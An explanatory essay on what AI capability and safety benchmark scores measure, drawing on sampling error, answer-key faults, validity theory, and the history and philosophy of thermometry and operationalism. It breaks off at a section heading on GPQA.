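# Are AI benchmarks revisable approximations? What capability and safety tests measure, and when they should change

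## What a benchmark score claims

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test capabilities, such as writing working code or solving mathematics problems. Others test safety, such as whether a system refuses to help someone plan a crime. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and companies and governments rely on them when deciding what to let it do. People disagree about how much a score establishes.

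### How a score comes about

Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) divides the classic machine-learning benchmark into a problem, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9. Part of the dataset is used for training and the rest is held back for testing. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a program labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks programs by it. The top program is called the "state of the art", but *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that this applies only to the specified task, which is one particular way of turning a problem into data.

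Benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text) mostly drop the training set and keep the rest. Each question or task is an item. It comes with an answer key or, if the task is to write a program, a grading test that runs the program and checks its behavior. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run the model on the benchmark. It puts the question in a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with the key. A match earns 1 and a miss earns 0. The score is the average, so a model that matches 400 keys out of 500 gets 80%. Small decisions in the harness can change the score, such as whether to accept "twelve" when the key has "12".

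This way of working dates from the late 1980s. Early AI researchers had promised machines that would translate languages or recognize objects within months or years; in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a good part of a visual system in one summer. The promises failed, funding shrank, and officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to work out whether anyone had made progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, they responded with the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same data, and the results are scored on data held back from the builders. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit DARPA's Charles Wayne with restarting American funding by emphasizing evaluation, and think that no other kind of program could have been funded at the time. A conference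 abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, says the scheme was an attempt to guard against fraud and turned out to speed up research. It also gave research groups a way to compare results. According to the report of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), even groups that tried to evaluate themselves could often only compare a system's current performance with its earlier performance.

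### Three gaps between a score and a truth

A score of 80% on a 500-item benchmark means that 400 answers matched the answer key, which is hard to dispute. It is less certain that the model can solve four in five problems of this kind, or that it is good at mathematics. The 500 items may be easier or harder than is typical. The answer key, or the software that applies it, may be wrong. The task may also be a poor test of the construct, the property that the benchmark's makers want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or harmlessness.

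Only bad luck in the sample comes with a neat formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts by supposing that somebody drew the items at random from an infinite, unseen pool of possible questions. What we would like to know is the model's average over the whole pool. For a score p on n items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the score and that average) is

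SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If we repeatedly drew new sets of 500 items and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the average score over the whole pool. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items, or 2,000.

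The items also have to be independent draws, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same correction would increase the uncertainty in the 80% example from 3.5 points to more than 10.

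Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 500 items. If we treat the two results as unrelated, the margin on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the 4-point lead could be noise. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, because models tend to miss the same questions and this comparison removes the variation from shared difficulty. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin drops to about 3.4 points, which is smaller than the lead.

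All of this assumes that the test items were drawn at random. In practice they may not be, as in a set of tests that DARPA ran on speech recognizers in June 1988. Each system transcribed 300 recorded sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers, and shared software counted the errors. Pallett, who documented the tests for the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement institute, acknowledged in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the bureau had taken the sentences in blocks and made no effort to pick recordings at random. Speakers tend to read carefully at the start of a recording session and more casually towards the end, so a block from one part of a session can differ from the whole session in ways that a standard error doesn't capture.

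Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for using a score to estimate performance on new data. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, they allow, though with wider error bounds. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks the independence between model and test. If a website posts a benchmark's questions with worked solutions, and a developer's crawler collects the page, the model may reproduce answers it could not have found itself. The interval around its 80% is still 3.5 points either way, because the formula uses only the score and the number of items.

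Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of error. Suppose that 25 of the 500 keys are wrong, that the model solves 80% of the items, and that it never gives the incorrect answer listed in a faulty key. On average it will score 76%, and the interval around that score stops just short of 80%. A larger benchmark with the same share of wrong keys makes this worse. With 5,000 items, the average score is still 76%, but the interval shrinks to about 1.2 points either way and so misses 80% by more.

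Scoring can go wrong even when the answer key is correct. In an earlier round of the DARPA tests, one laboratory's system treated San Diego as two words, while the official word list had the single entry "SAN-DIEGO". This complicated the scoring even though the system had not misrecognized the words. The scoring software also introduced errors. It aligned each transcript with the correct sentence in whatever way gave the lowest penalty, so with a poor transcript it found chance matches and counted a dropped word plus an added word as one substitution. Pallett reports a simulation by a researcher named Hunt of a very poor recognizer that dropped 26.9% of the words, which the software scored as 0.16%. The software's figure for words correctly recognized was much closer, at 19.4% against a true 19.0%, so its reliability depended on the measure. For a good recognizer, Hunt found hardly any bias.

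The gap between task and construct would remain even with perfect answer keys and unlimited items. The 1988 test sentences all came from a stock of 2,800 with a vocabulary of 991 entries, and people read them aloud for the recording. A recognizer could do very well on those and badly on somebody talking freely about something else. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a well-known case from computer vision in which programs recognized cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. On a test set of ordinary farm photographs, such a program would seem to have learned what a cow is. Adding another million farm photographs would not reveal that it had learned, at least in part, to detect grass.

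In educational and psychological testing, reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. If it scores 80% on 500 items one day and 74% on the same items another day, the measurement is not very reliable. Averaging over repeated runs helps up to a point. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, and finds that asking each question many times can remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

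Validity is how well evidence and argument support what someone concludes from a score. A model may score 80% on an arithmetic test every time, but that would still be poor support for the conclusion that it can construct proofs. People disagree about whether validity belongs to the test itself or to the conclusion. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford course book on AI measurement, calls reliability a solved problem because good tools exist for measuring and improving it. It calls validity the hard part because no purely statistical procedure can settle it. "Solved" overstates how reliable scores are in practice, since the same chapter reports that variation from prompt wording and from graders is often larger than the differences between the models being compared.

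### Levels, ranks and distances

People draw several kinds of conclusions from the same table of results, and some need more support than others. A model's absolute score is the level it reaches, such as 80%, and its ranking is its place among other models, such as second out of ten. Miller thinks a score usually has no meaning by itself and makes sense mainly when compared with other models' scores.

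A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its faults make their absolute scores wrong. Suppose two models truly solve 80% and 70% of the items on the earlier benchmark with 5% bad answer keys. They will score about 76% and 66.5%, which are both too low but in the right order. Other faults can change the order. For example, a contaminated model can outscore a better one that never saw the answers. Nguyen also describes what researchers call the benchmark lottery, the hypothesis that small changes to the tasks in a comparison can considerably reorder the methods.

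Saying how much better one model is than another requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in the property being measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because the difference in temperature between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as that between 20 and 30. On a benchmark of 500 items, going from 40% to 50% and going from 85% to 95% both mean 50 more items scored as correct. But if the remaining items are the hardest, the second gain may require a far larger improvement in the model. Equal differences in percentage are equal differences in the number of items, but item counts can't establish whether they are also equal differences in ability.

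### Fact, approximation or tool

One could read the 80% as a fact about the system, namely that the model matched 400 of these 500 answer keys under this harness on this date. That stays true even if half the keys turn out to be wrong, but it is nearly useless to anyone who wants to know how well the model does mathematics. Freiesleben and Zezulka start from a position close to this. They write that scores at best measure performance relative to a specific dataset and learning problem, though they think added assumptions can justify broader conclusions.

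The score can also be read as an approximation to a fact that nobody can observe directly, which is how Nguyen presents benchmarks. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so a benchmark uses a representative set of examples instead. On this reading, it makes sense to ask how far off the 80% is if we can say what it is meant to approximate. The candidates so far include the average over a pool of similar questions, the score under a perfect answer key, and an amount of mathematical ability, which may not be a single quantity.

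Another view is that a benchmark score is a tool, to be judged only by whether it serves its purpose. Before AI researchers adopted the word, a benchmark in computing was a program that a buyer ran on several machines to decide which one to purchase. The buyer did not need to know a machine's true speed, if there is such a thing, as long as the test picked out the right machine.

What counts as a defect depends on how the score is read. If the score is only a count of answers that match the key, the twenty-five wrong keys don't make it inaccurate. If it is an approximation, they are errors in it. If it is a tool for choosing between two models, they may not matter, as long as the better model still scores higher. Philosophers of measurement have argued over much the same choice for thermometers and other instruments.

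Calling benchmarks "revisable approximations" makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. "Approximation" means that a score lies at some distance from a true value, while "revisable" means only that people may have reason to change the benchmark.

A score can be both approximate and impossible to revise. If a developer withdraws a model the day after its test and deletes every copy, the 80% score is still an estimate with a margin of error of 3.5 points, but nobody can improve on it.

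Benchmarks are often revised without any error to correct. A few years after the 1988 tests, Wayne announced plans in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* to replace the test sentences with a more challenging collection. He mentions no fault in the old ones. MNIST is a similar case, since the best methods now reach about 99.87% and researchers regard it as essentially solved. The choice between "SAN-DIEGO" and "SAN DIEGO" can also be revised, but it is a convention, with no true spelling to approximate.

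Organizers can even deliberately revise a test in a way that makes its score less accurate. For the October 1987 round of the DARPA tests, organizers gave four of the speakers 10 sentences each that a system had made errors on that March, because they hoped to show step-by-step progress on difficult material. Pallett acknowledges that this made the overall result lower than random selection would have, and he recommends reporting the difficult sentences separately. He adds that nobody completed the progress analysis that the organizers had chosen these sentences for.

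## How measures improve without a known true value

If a benchmark score is an approximation, it must approximate something. The average score over a pool of similar questions is a fairly clear candidate. Mathematical ability is a less clear one, because nobody has a better instrument to check the benchmark against. Early researchers on temperature had the same problem. They argued about thermometers and improved them for some two hundred years before physicists agreed on what temperature was, and philosophers still disagree about why their methods worked.

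### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

To make a mercury thermometer, you mark the level of mercury in a sealed tube as 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks into 100 equal steps. This assumes that mercury expands by the same amount with every degree. To check that, you could plot the mercury's volume against the real temperature and see whether the line is straight, but you would need a thermometer you already trust. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but nobody can test the theory without a thermometer either. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, recalls in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that this circularity left him stuck. His way out became the main idea of his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

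The problem had practical consequences, because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. A set of lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces Chang's comparison of three of them, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers set them to. Between those points, when the mercury thermometer reads 25 in a bath, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5. Someone who trusts the mercury thermometer will conclude that water expands unevenly, but someone who trusts the water thermometer can conclude the same about mercury.

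Foundationalists hold that knowledge rests on beliefs that need no further support. A foundationalist about measurement would need at least one reading beyond doubt, and none of the three columns provides one. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another as parts of a system. The usual objection is that a system can be consistent and still be wrong. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks coherentism works better as an account of how knowledge progresses than of what justifies it. People can adopt a system they suspect is flawed and then use it to find the flaws.

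### From cold hands to absolute temperature

People first judged temperature by feel. Then they filled glass tubes with liquid and noticed that the level rose when the surroundings felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. Historians call this device a thermoscope because it shows whether something has become hotter or colder but doesn't give a number. The only reason to trust it was that it matched what people felt.

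People soon used the thermoscope to overrule how things felt. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a while, then put both in a bucket of lukewarm water, the water will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope gives a single reading for the bucket. Chang says that scientists came to trust it more than their own sensations because it was more consistent. They did so without knowing the water's true temperature.

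The next step was to add numerical scales, which required fixed points such as the boiling point of water. These points were imperfect, since water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, even at constant air pressure. Still, numerical scales let people compare thermometers closely. Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French scientist, asked for comparability, meaning that instruments of the same type should give the same reading in the same conditions. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. Matching readings don't prove that the thermometers are accurate, because all thermometers of one type may share an error.

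Each of these scales still depended on a particular substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature by the workings of a perfect heat engine, which nobody can build. A perfect gas would expand in proportion to this temperature, but real gases are imperfect. So physicists took a gas thermometer's reading as a first estimate, used it to measure how far the gas departed from perfect behavior, corrected the scale, and repeated the process with the corrected scale. NYU's notes credit this method to Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier.

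Chang's name for the whole pattern is epistemic iteration. People create successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, in order to meet certain aims of inquiry better. The phrase borrows from mathematics, where iteration means repeating a calculation on its own output. Newton's method, for example, finds a number x at which a function f(x) equals zero. It starts from a guess and improves each estimate by the rule

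xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ) / f′(xₙ)

where f′ is the slope of the function. To find the square root of 2, take f(x) = x² − 2 and a first guess of 1. The rule gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. The method can fail, for instance if the first guess is too far off, but we can check the result by squaring it, which gives about 2.000007. So there is another way of finding out whether the answer is right. With epistemic iteration there isn't. No operation like squaring shows how far a thermometer is from the real temperature.

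Repeating a measurement can remove some errors and leave others, so readings can converge on a wrong value. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids that started at different temperatures, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the fluids' temperatures, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose the mixture would settle at 60 degrees if the vessel had no effect, and the vessel makes up a fifth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the mixture settles at 58, then 59.6, then 59.92, so the error due to the vessel shrinks toward zero. But if the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the readings will settle near 63 and look just as stable.

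Chang argues that truth can't serve as a yardstick for scientific progress, even if it is the ultimate aim of science, because nobody can apply it. For him, progress means improving qualities that people can assess, such as precision, consistency, scope and the ability to predict new phenomena. He calls it enrichment when people refine a system without rejecting any of it, as they did by adding numbers to the thermoscope. He calls it self-correction when they change what they started with, and compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses by looking through the glasses. Iteration can also fail to produce progress, as in his example of alchemy, and people then need a new starting point.

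The qualities on Chang's list can conflict. Switching a writing test from essays to multiple choice would make scoring more consistent, but the test might cover less of what people mean by writing well. It isn't obvious whether consistency or scope should count for more.

### Agreement between unlike instruments

Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century English potter, wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury thermometers don't work at those temperatures because the mercury vaporizes and the glass melts. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a scale on it. He set zero at red heat and assumed that shrinkage above that point was proportional to temperature. Later he converted his degrees to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, whose range overlapped with both the mercury and clay scales. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F, more than twice as hot as the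 surface of the sun (Chang, "Operationalism," *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2009).

The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver's melting point couldn't be as far above red heat as Wedgwood's figures implied, because anyone who works with silver crucibles knows how soon silver melts once it glows bright red. Others estimated high temperatures from how long a hot object took to cool, or from the expansion of air. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each of these alternatives was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own method. A cooling time, for example, only gives a temperature if you assume a law of cooling. The main strength of the alternatives was that they agreed with each other.

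Realists have a good explanation of why agreement between instruments should count. They think temperature is an objective property with true values, which instruments can get right or wrong. A method that uses a cooling lump of metal has little in common with one that uses a trapped volume of air, so their errors would probably have different causes. If both methods give the same numbers, the most likely reason is that a single property affects both. On this view, coherence justifies a belief only because it is evidence of a common cause, which people then have good reason to call temperature.

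Two instruments can agree without measuring the same thing. Among schoolchildren of different ages, a tape measure and a vocabulary test would produce roughly the same ranking, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among adults, the agreement would mostly disappear. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the instruments work in very different ways and when it holds across a wide range of cases. Agreement between two AI benchmarks that take questions from the same website would be weak evidence, since contamination could raise scores on both.

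Agreement between instruments also leaves the choice of scale open, because instruments that agree on a temperature would also agree on its square. A realist can pick the quantity with the simplest relations to everything else. Some conventionalists recommend the same choice, but because it keeps the laws of physics simple.

A realist about AI could argue in the same way from agreement among benchmarks to a single underlying capability. The argument is weaker than it was for temperature, partly because the ranking of models depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 60% on translation, while another scores 70% and 85%. If the two tests count equally, the better translator leads by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts double, the better coder leads by 80 to 75. Comparing the temperatures of two baths requires no such weights. *Towards Measurement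 Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists intelligence, robustness, fairness and alignment among the attributes people try to measure in AI, and describes them as partially overlapping at best or ill-defined.

It is also unclear whether a benchmark score describes a model alone or the model with its tools, whereas it is usually obvious what a thermometer has been put in. A language model may get a long multiplication wrong by itself and right with a calculator. People often use models with tools and other software, so a test of the model alone and a test of the whole system could both be accurate and still give different results.

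Finally, we can infer what a system can do from its capability score only if we also have a scale of task difficulty. We know a pan at 400°C will melt lead because lead's melting point, 327°C, is on the same scale. To predict whether a model will manage a given task, we likewise have to estimate how hard the task is, perhaps from how long it takes a human expert. Whether models and tasks fit on one scale with equal units is a further statistical question.

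Thermometry may also have been an unusually favorable case. *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, an online review of Chang's book, points out that most of the big regularities the thermometer makers needed did exist. Their history is a less useful guide to a field where such regularities may be missing.

### When the test defines the property

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him. All the existing gauges failed, so he had to establish new measures as he kept breaking his own records. In 1927 he proposed that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which people measure it, a view that became known as operationalism. Measuring a table with a ruler and calculating the distance to the moon from the travel time of light are different operations, so for Bridgman they involved different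 concepts of length. He allowed scientists to use one name for both if the results agreed wherever both methods applied, but regarded this as a practical convenience.

A strict operationalist would say that "reasoning", as measured by a benchmark, is whatever the benchmark tests, so the score doesn't approximate anything else. One advantage of this view is that two researchers can agree that a model scored 80% even if they disagree about whether machines reason. Another is that it discourages people from treating a result on school mathematics as evidence of ability in mathematical research, because the test includes no operation that measures research ability.

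Perrier comes close to this position, arguing that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. But Perrier wants formal criteria for when a number meaningfully represents a property, and doesn't conclude that every test is acceptable.

In his encyclopedia entry, Chang discusses the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it is a good one. On a strictly operationalist reading, the 25 wrong answers in the mathematics benchmark's key are correct by definition, and a model that solves those problems is worse at "mathematics" than one that reproduces the mistakes. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that operationalism would multiply concepts without end. For benchmarks, each correction to an answer key would create a new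 property. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his original statement of operationalism went too far when taken out of context.

Chang defends a milder version. He notes that people do many things with heat besides measuring it. Potters knew that fire makes things hotter, that burning more fuel produces more heat, and that hot objects cool down in air. This knowledge let Daniell criticize Wedgwood's numbers. People can criticize a benchmark in the same way. If the top model on a coding benchmark kept writing programs that experienced programmers couldn't get to run, they would have good reason to doubt the benchmark, even without a better one.

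Operational definitions can also serve as temporary tools. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, though he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, scientists use such definitions to specify, partially and temporarily, how they use a term. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) quotes Chang's description of operational analysis as a "diagnostic tool" for finding where knowledge is weak. The paper finds such a weakness in machine learning, where researchers compare methods on a set of datasets and hope the results will hold for others, but lack a clear account of which datasets belong to the same domain.

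### Good enough for a purpose

Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, judges a scientific model by whether people can do a particular job with it, and she intends her definitions to cover other tools too. A tool is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who the users are, what method they follow and under what circumstances. In one of her examples, a model of storm surges (the rise in sea level near a hurricane) is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method in normal conditions, are very likely to predict correctly whether the water will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours.

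A model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Its equations may be very accurate but too complicated for users to find the explanation they want. It can also succeed despite large errors, if they reliably cancel out. Parker describes a model of the Rhine delta that researchers built to compare water policies through the end of the century. They had five years to explore many courses of action, so the model had to be fast as well as sufficiently accurate.

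A company choosing between two AI models for drafting letters may be able to use a benchmark with some wrong answer keys, if the better drafter nearly always gets the higher score. The same benchmark may be inadequate for deciding whether to let the chosen model send letters that no human has read, because the company then needs to know how often the model makes serious mistakes, and it can't learn that from a ranking.

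Judging a benchmark by its adequacy for a purpose can still rule it out, even though every benchmark is surely adequate for something, such as checking that the software runs. Parker mentions a weak definition, on which a tool is adequate if some possible way of using it would at least sometimes achieve the purpose, but she sets it aside in favor of stronger ones. On her stronger definitions, being adequate for one purpose does not make a tool adequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents a case in which climate scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

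When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. This is sensible for climate scientists, who may be unable to promise a forecast within a stated margin but can still show what might happen. But benchmark makers could abuse this approach by giving their test a more modest purpose every time it fails. The best protection is to state the purpose and the required performance in advance, as Parker says some engineers do when they test the components of a computer model.

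Showing that a tool is adequate can also be hard or impossible. A simulation of how radioactive material would spread from a breached nuclear reactor needs to be checked before a breach happens. Evaluators can test it on other materials in other places, but then they have to judge how well those results apply to the reactor. If the test sites are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success at the test sites may be weak evidence that the simulation is good enough for the reactor.

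Benchmarks face a further difficulty because one group makes them and another uses them. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the adequacy-for-purpose view from models to scientific data. In reply, Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Something similar happens when researchers publish a benchmark for comparing methods and a company later uses it to choose a product. The researchers never examined that use, and the company may know little about how they wrote the items.

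### Whose purposes?

Different people want different things from the same test. In *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue from an adequacy-for-purpose view that scientific assessment can include goals that philosophers have traditionally classed as non-epistemic, meaning goals other than knowledge, such as protecting a town from floods. On a pluralist view of benchmarks, communities with different values may reasonably build different tests, and none has to be the one test that measures what a model is really like.

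Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks help shape what AI models appear to be, and that they risk treating one culture's outlook as universal. Her World Values Benchmark compares a language model's answers with those that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, without marking any answer as correct. On a question about having homosexual neighbors, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

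Evaluators choose questions and countries based on what they care about. Once they have chosen, they don't decide how far the model's answers are from the Dutch ones, and they can measure that distance badly. So this is not relativism in the sense that any verdict is as good as any other. Johnson's first version used single prompts and gave unstable results. She then used sets of prompts, which made the measure more reliable, and later corrected for bias in how the model responded to the answer options. A pluralist can call the last version better than the first without believing that a model's values have one true score.

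Pluralism leaves some disputes open. One community may want a chatbot to answer a question about drug doses, while another wants it to refuse. Each can test accurately for the behavior it wants, but they can't settle who is right by testing more.

### What a corrected answer key corrects

Suppose the makers of the 500-item mathematics benchmark correct the 25 wrong answers in its answer key, and a model's score rises from 76% to 80%. A realist can say that the score is now closer to a true value, though realism doesn't guarantee that such revisions will happen. Chang's account leads us to expect revision because it treats every standard as provisional. He could call the new key an improvement because it fits better with the rest of mathematical knowledge, without claiming that 80% is closer to a real quantity of ability.

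A strict operationalist would say that the makers replaced one property with another rather than correcting anything, and that 76% was exactly right for the old property. On Parker's view, whether this was a correction depends on what people use the score for, and approximation matters only when that use requires an accurate figure.

A person can hold several of these views together. For example, a realist about temperature could be a pluralist about tests of a chatbot's politeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the main accounts of measurement as mostly complementary, with each highlighting a different aspect of it.

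Parker's view and pluralism also give reasons to revise a test that contains no errors. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Europe expanded the idea of a car's "crashworthiness" to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The older tests may have measured passenger protection well. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that, similarly, if monitoring showed that users often misunderstood working code written by AI, developers could start testing how readable it is. The earlier scores would still accurately reflect whether the code ran.

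## What must be argued before a score supports a conclusion

A test can accurately measure whether AI-written code runs and still not show whether a company's programmers will be able to maintain it. Using the test score to draw a conclusion about maintainability requires a further argument. Researchers in psychological and educational testing have studied what such arguments need for decades, in a field called validity theory, and they disagree about what validity is.

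### A feature of the test or of the conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two main positions. On the correspondence account, which they associate with a 2004 paper by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, validity is a feature of the test or its results. A test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. The 500-item mathematics benchmark would be valid only if mathematical ability exists in language models and having more of it causes a model to score higher. If a model scores well only because it memorized the answers, its mathematical ability did not cause the score, even if the score happens to match that ability.

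In Michael Kane's argument-based account (2013), validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it, so the same score can support one conclusion well and another badly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blunt earlier version of this idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Validity in this sense comes in degrees and can change while the test stays the same. If an engineer finds a benchmark's questions in a model's training data, for example, earlier conclusions from that model's score lose support.

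The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about whether a test is valid. Suppose scores on International Math Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on linear algebra questions from a college textbook, but people disagree about whether the Olympiad problems test mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition. Salaudeen and colleagues side with the testing researchers Lissitz and Samuelsen, who would accept the Olympiad test as valid for making that prediction. A follower of Borsboom could call the test useful, but wouldn't call it a valid measure of reasoning until someone showed that reasoning causes the scores.

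Freiesleben and Zezulka nevertheless think the accounts complement each other. The correspondence account describes what has to exist for a measurement to be valid (an ontology), while the argument-based account describes how people can come to have good reasons for believing that it is valid (an epistemology). For example, whether a model worked out its answers or remembered them is a fact about the model that holds before anyone investigates, but investigators still need to know what evidence would settle it and how confident they can be in the meantime. Combining the accounts in this way works well for conclusions about abilities but less well for pure prediction, because someone who only wants to forecast textbook scores may not need an ontology of reasoning.

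### From a measurement to an inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the argument-based account and write its basic form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion inferred from them. If the measurements are right and the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. For example, M(F) might be a model's score of 80% on 500 items, A the assumption that the items are a random sample from a larger pool and that the model has never seen them, and I the conclusion that the model would probably score around 80% on the whole pool. If the model had seen the items, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

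Their four-step procedure comes from educational testing. Researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw, including the property it concerns and how widely it should apply. Next they list conditions under which it would follow. Then they gather evidence for and against each condition. Finally they narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports and repeat the steps with the narrower version. Kane compares the parts of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can make the bridge useless even if the others are sound, so it makes sense to inspect the weakest first.

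Most conclusions combine several smaller inferences, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions for five of them:

| Inference | What it goes from and to | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | From results on the test items to expected results on new items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
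| Extrapolation | From one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | From a set of benchmarks to the task in general | The test problem captures the task; the data represent its range; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | From the best result so far to the best result possible | The models are diverse enough and the data plentiful enough; the data include the relevant features |
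| Decision | From performance to an action | The decision rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful systemic effects |

The conditions are sufficient, so weaker ones may be enough in a particular case. An inference can also fail for absolute scores but hold for rankings. Extrapolation from scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, largely follows this pattern.

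Extrapolation and conceptualization are easy to confuse. You can check an extrapolation from one mathematics benchmark by running the same models on others, but to check a conceptualization you have to think about what mathematics involves. If every benchmark supplies the problem and asks for a final number, models could do well on all of them without being able to find a problem worth solving or write a proof that others can follow.

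The predictability inference concerns the limits of what any model could predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate it with the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict how the lives of American children had turned out at age 15. The organizers had data from six rounds of interviews with more than 4,200 families over 15 years. The 160 submissions predicted outcomes such as school grades and material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades.

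Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions of life outcomes from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, though often better than chance. The variety of the submissions supports a stronger conclusion, that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because it's less likely that everyone chose the wrong method. But the data had 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, which makes it hard to learn which features matter. Researchers also later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, and learned that one child had done better at school than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Likewise, if every current language model fails a benchmark, that is only weak evidence that no model could pass it.

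A decision needs further argument because it depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Energy companies use weather models to decide when to run backup fossil-fuel plants. The model with the lowest average error might be the wrong choice if it makes its largest errors on the coldest, stillest days, when a shortage does the most harm. Judging a model by its intended use is close to Parker's adequacy for purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the interpretation of a score from its use. A company can interpret a score correctly and still have no good reason to act on it, so refusing to act need not cast doubt on the interpretation.

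### From GPQA to "graduate-level reasoning"

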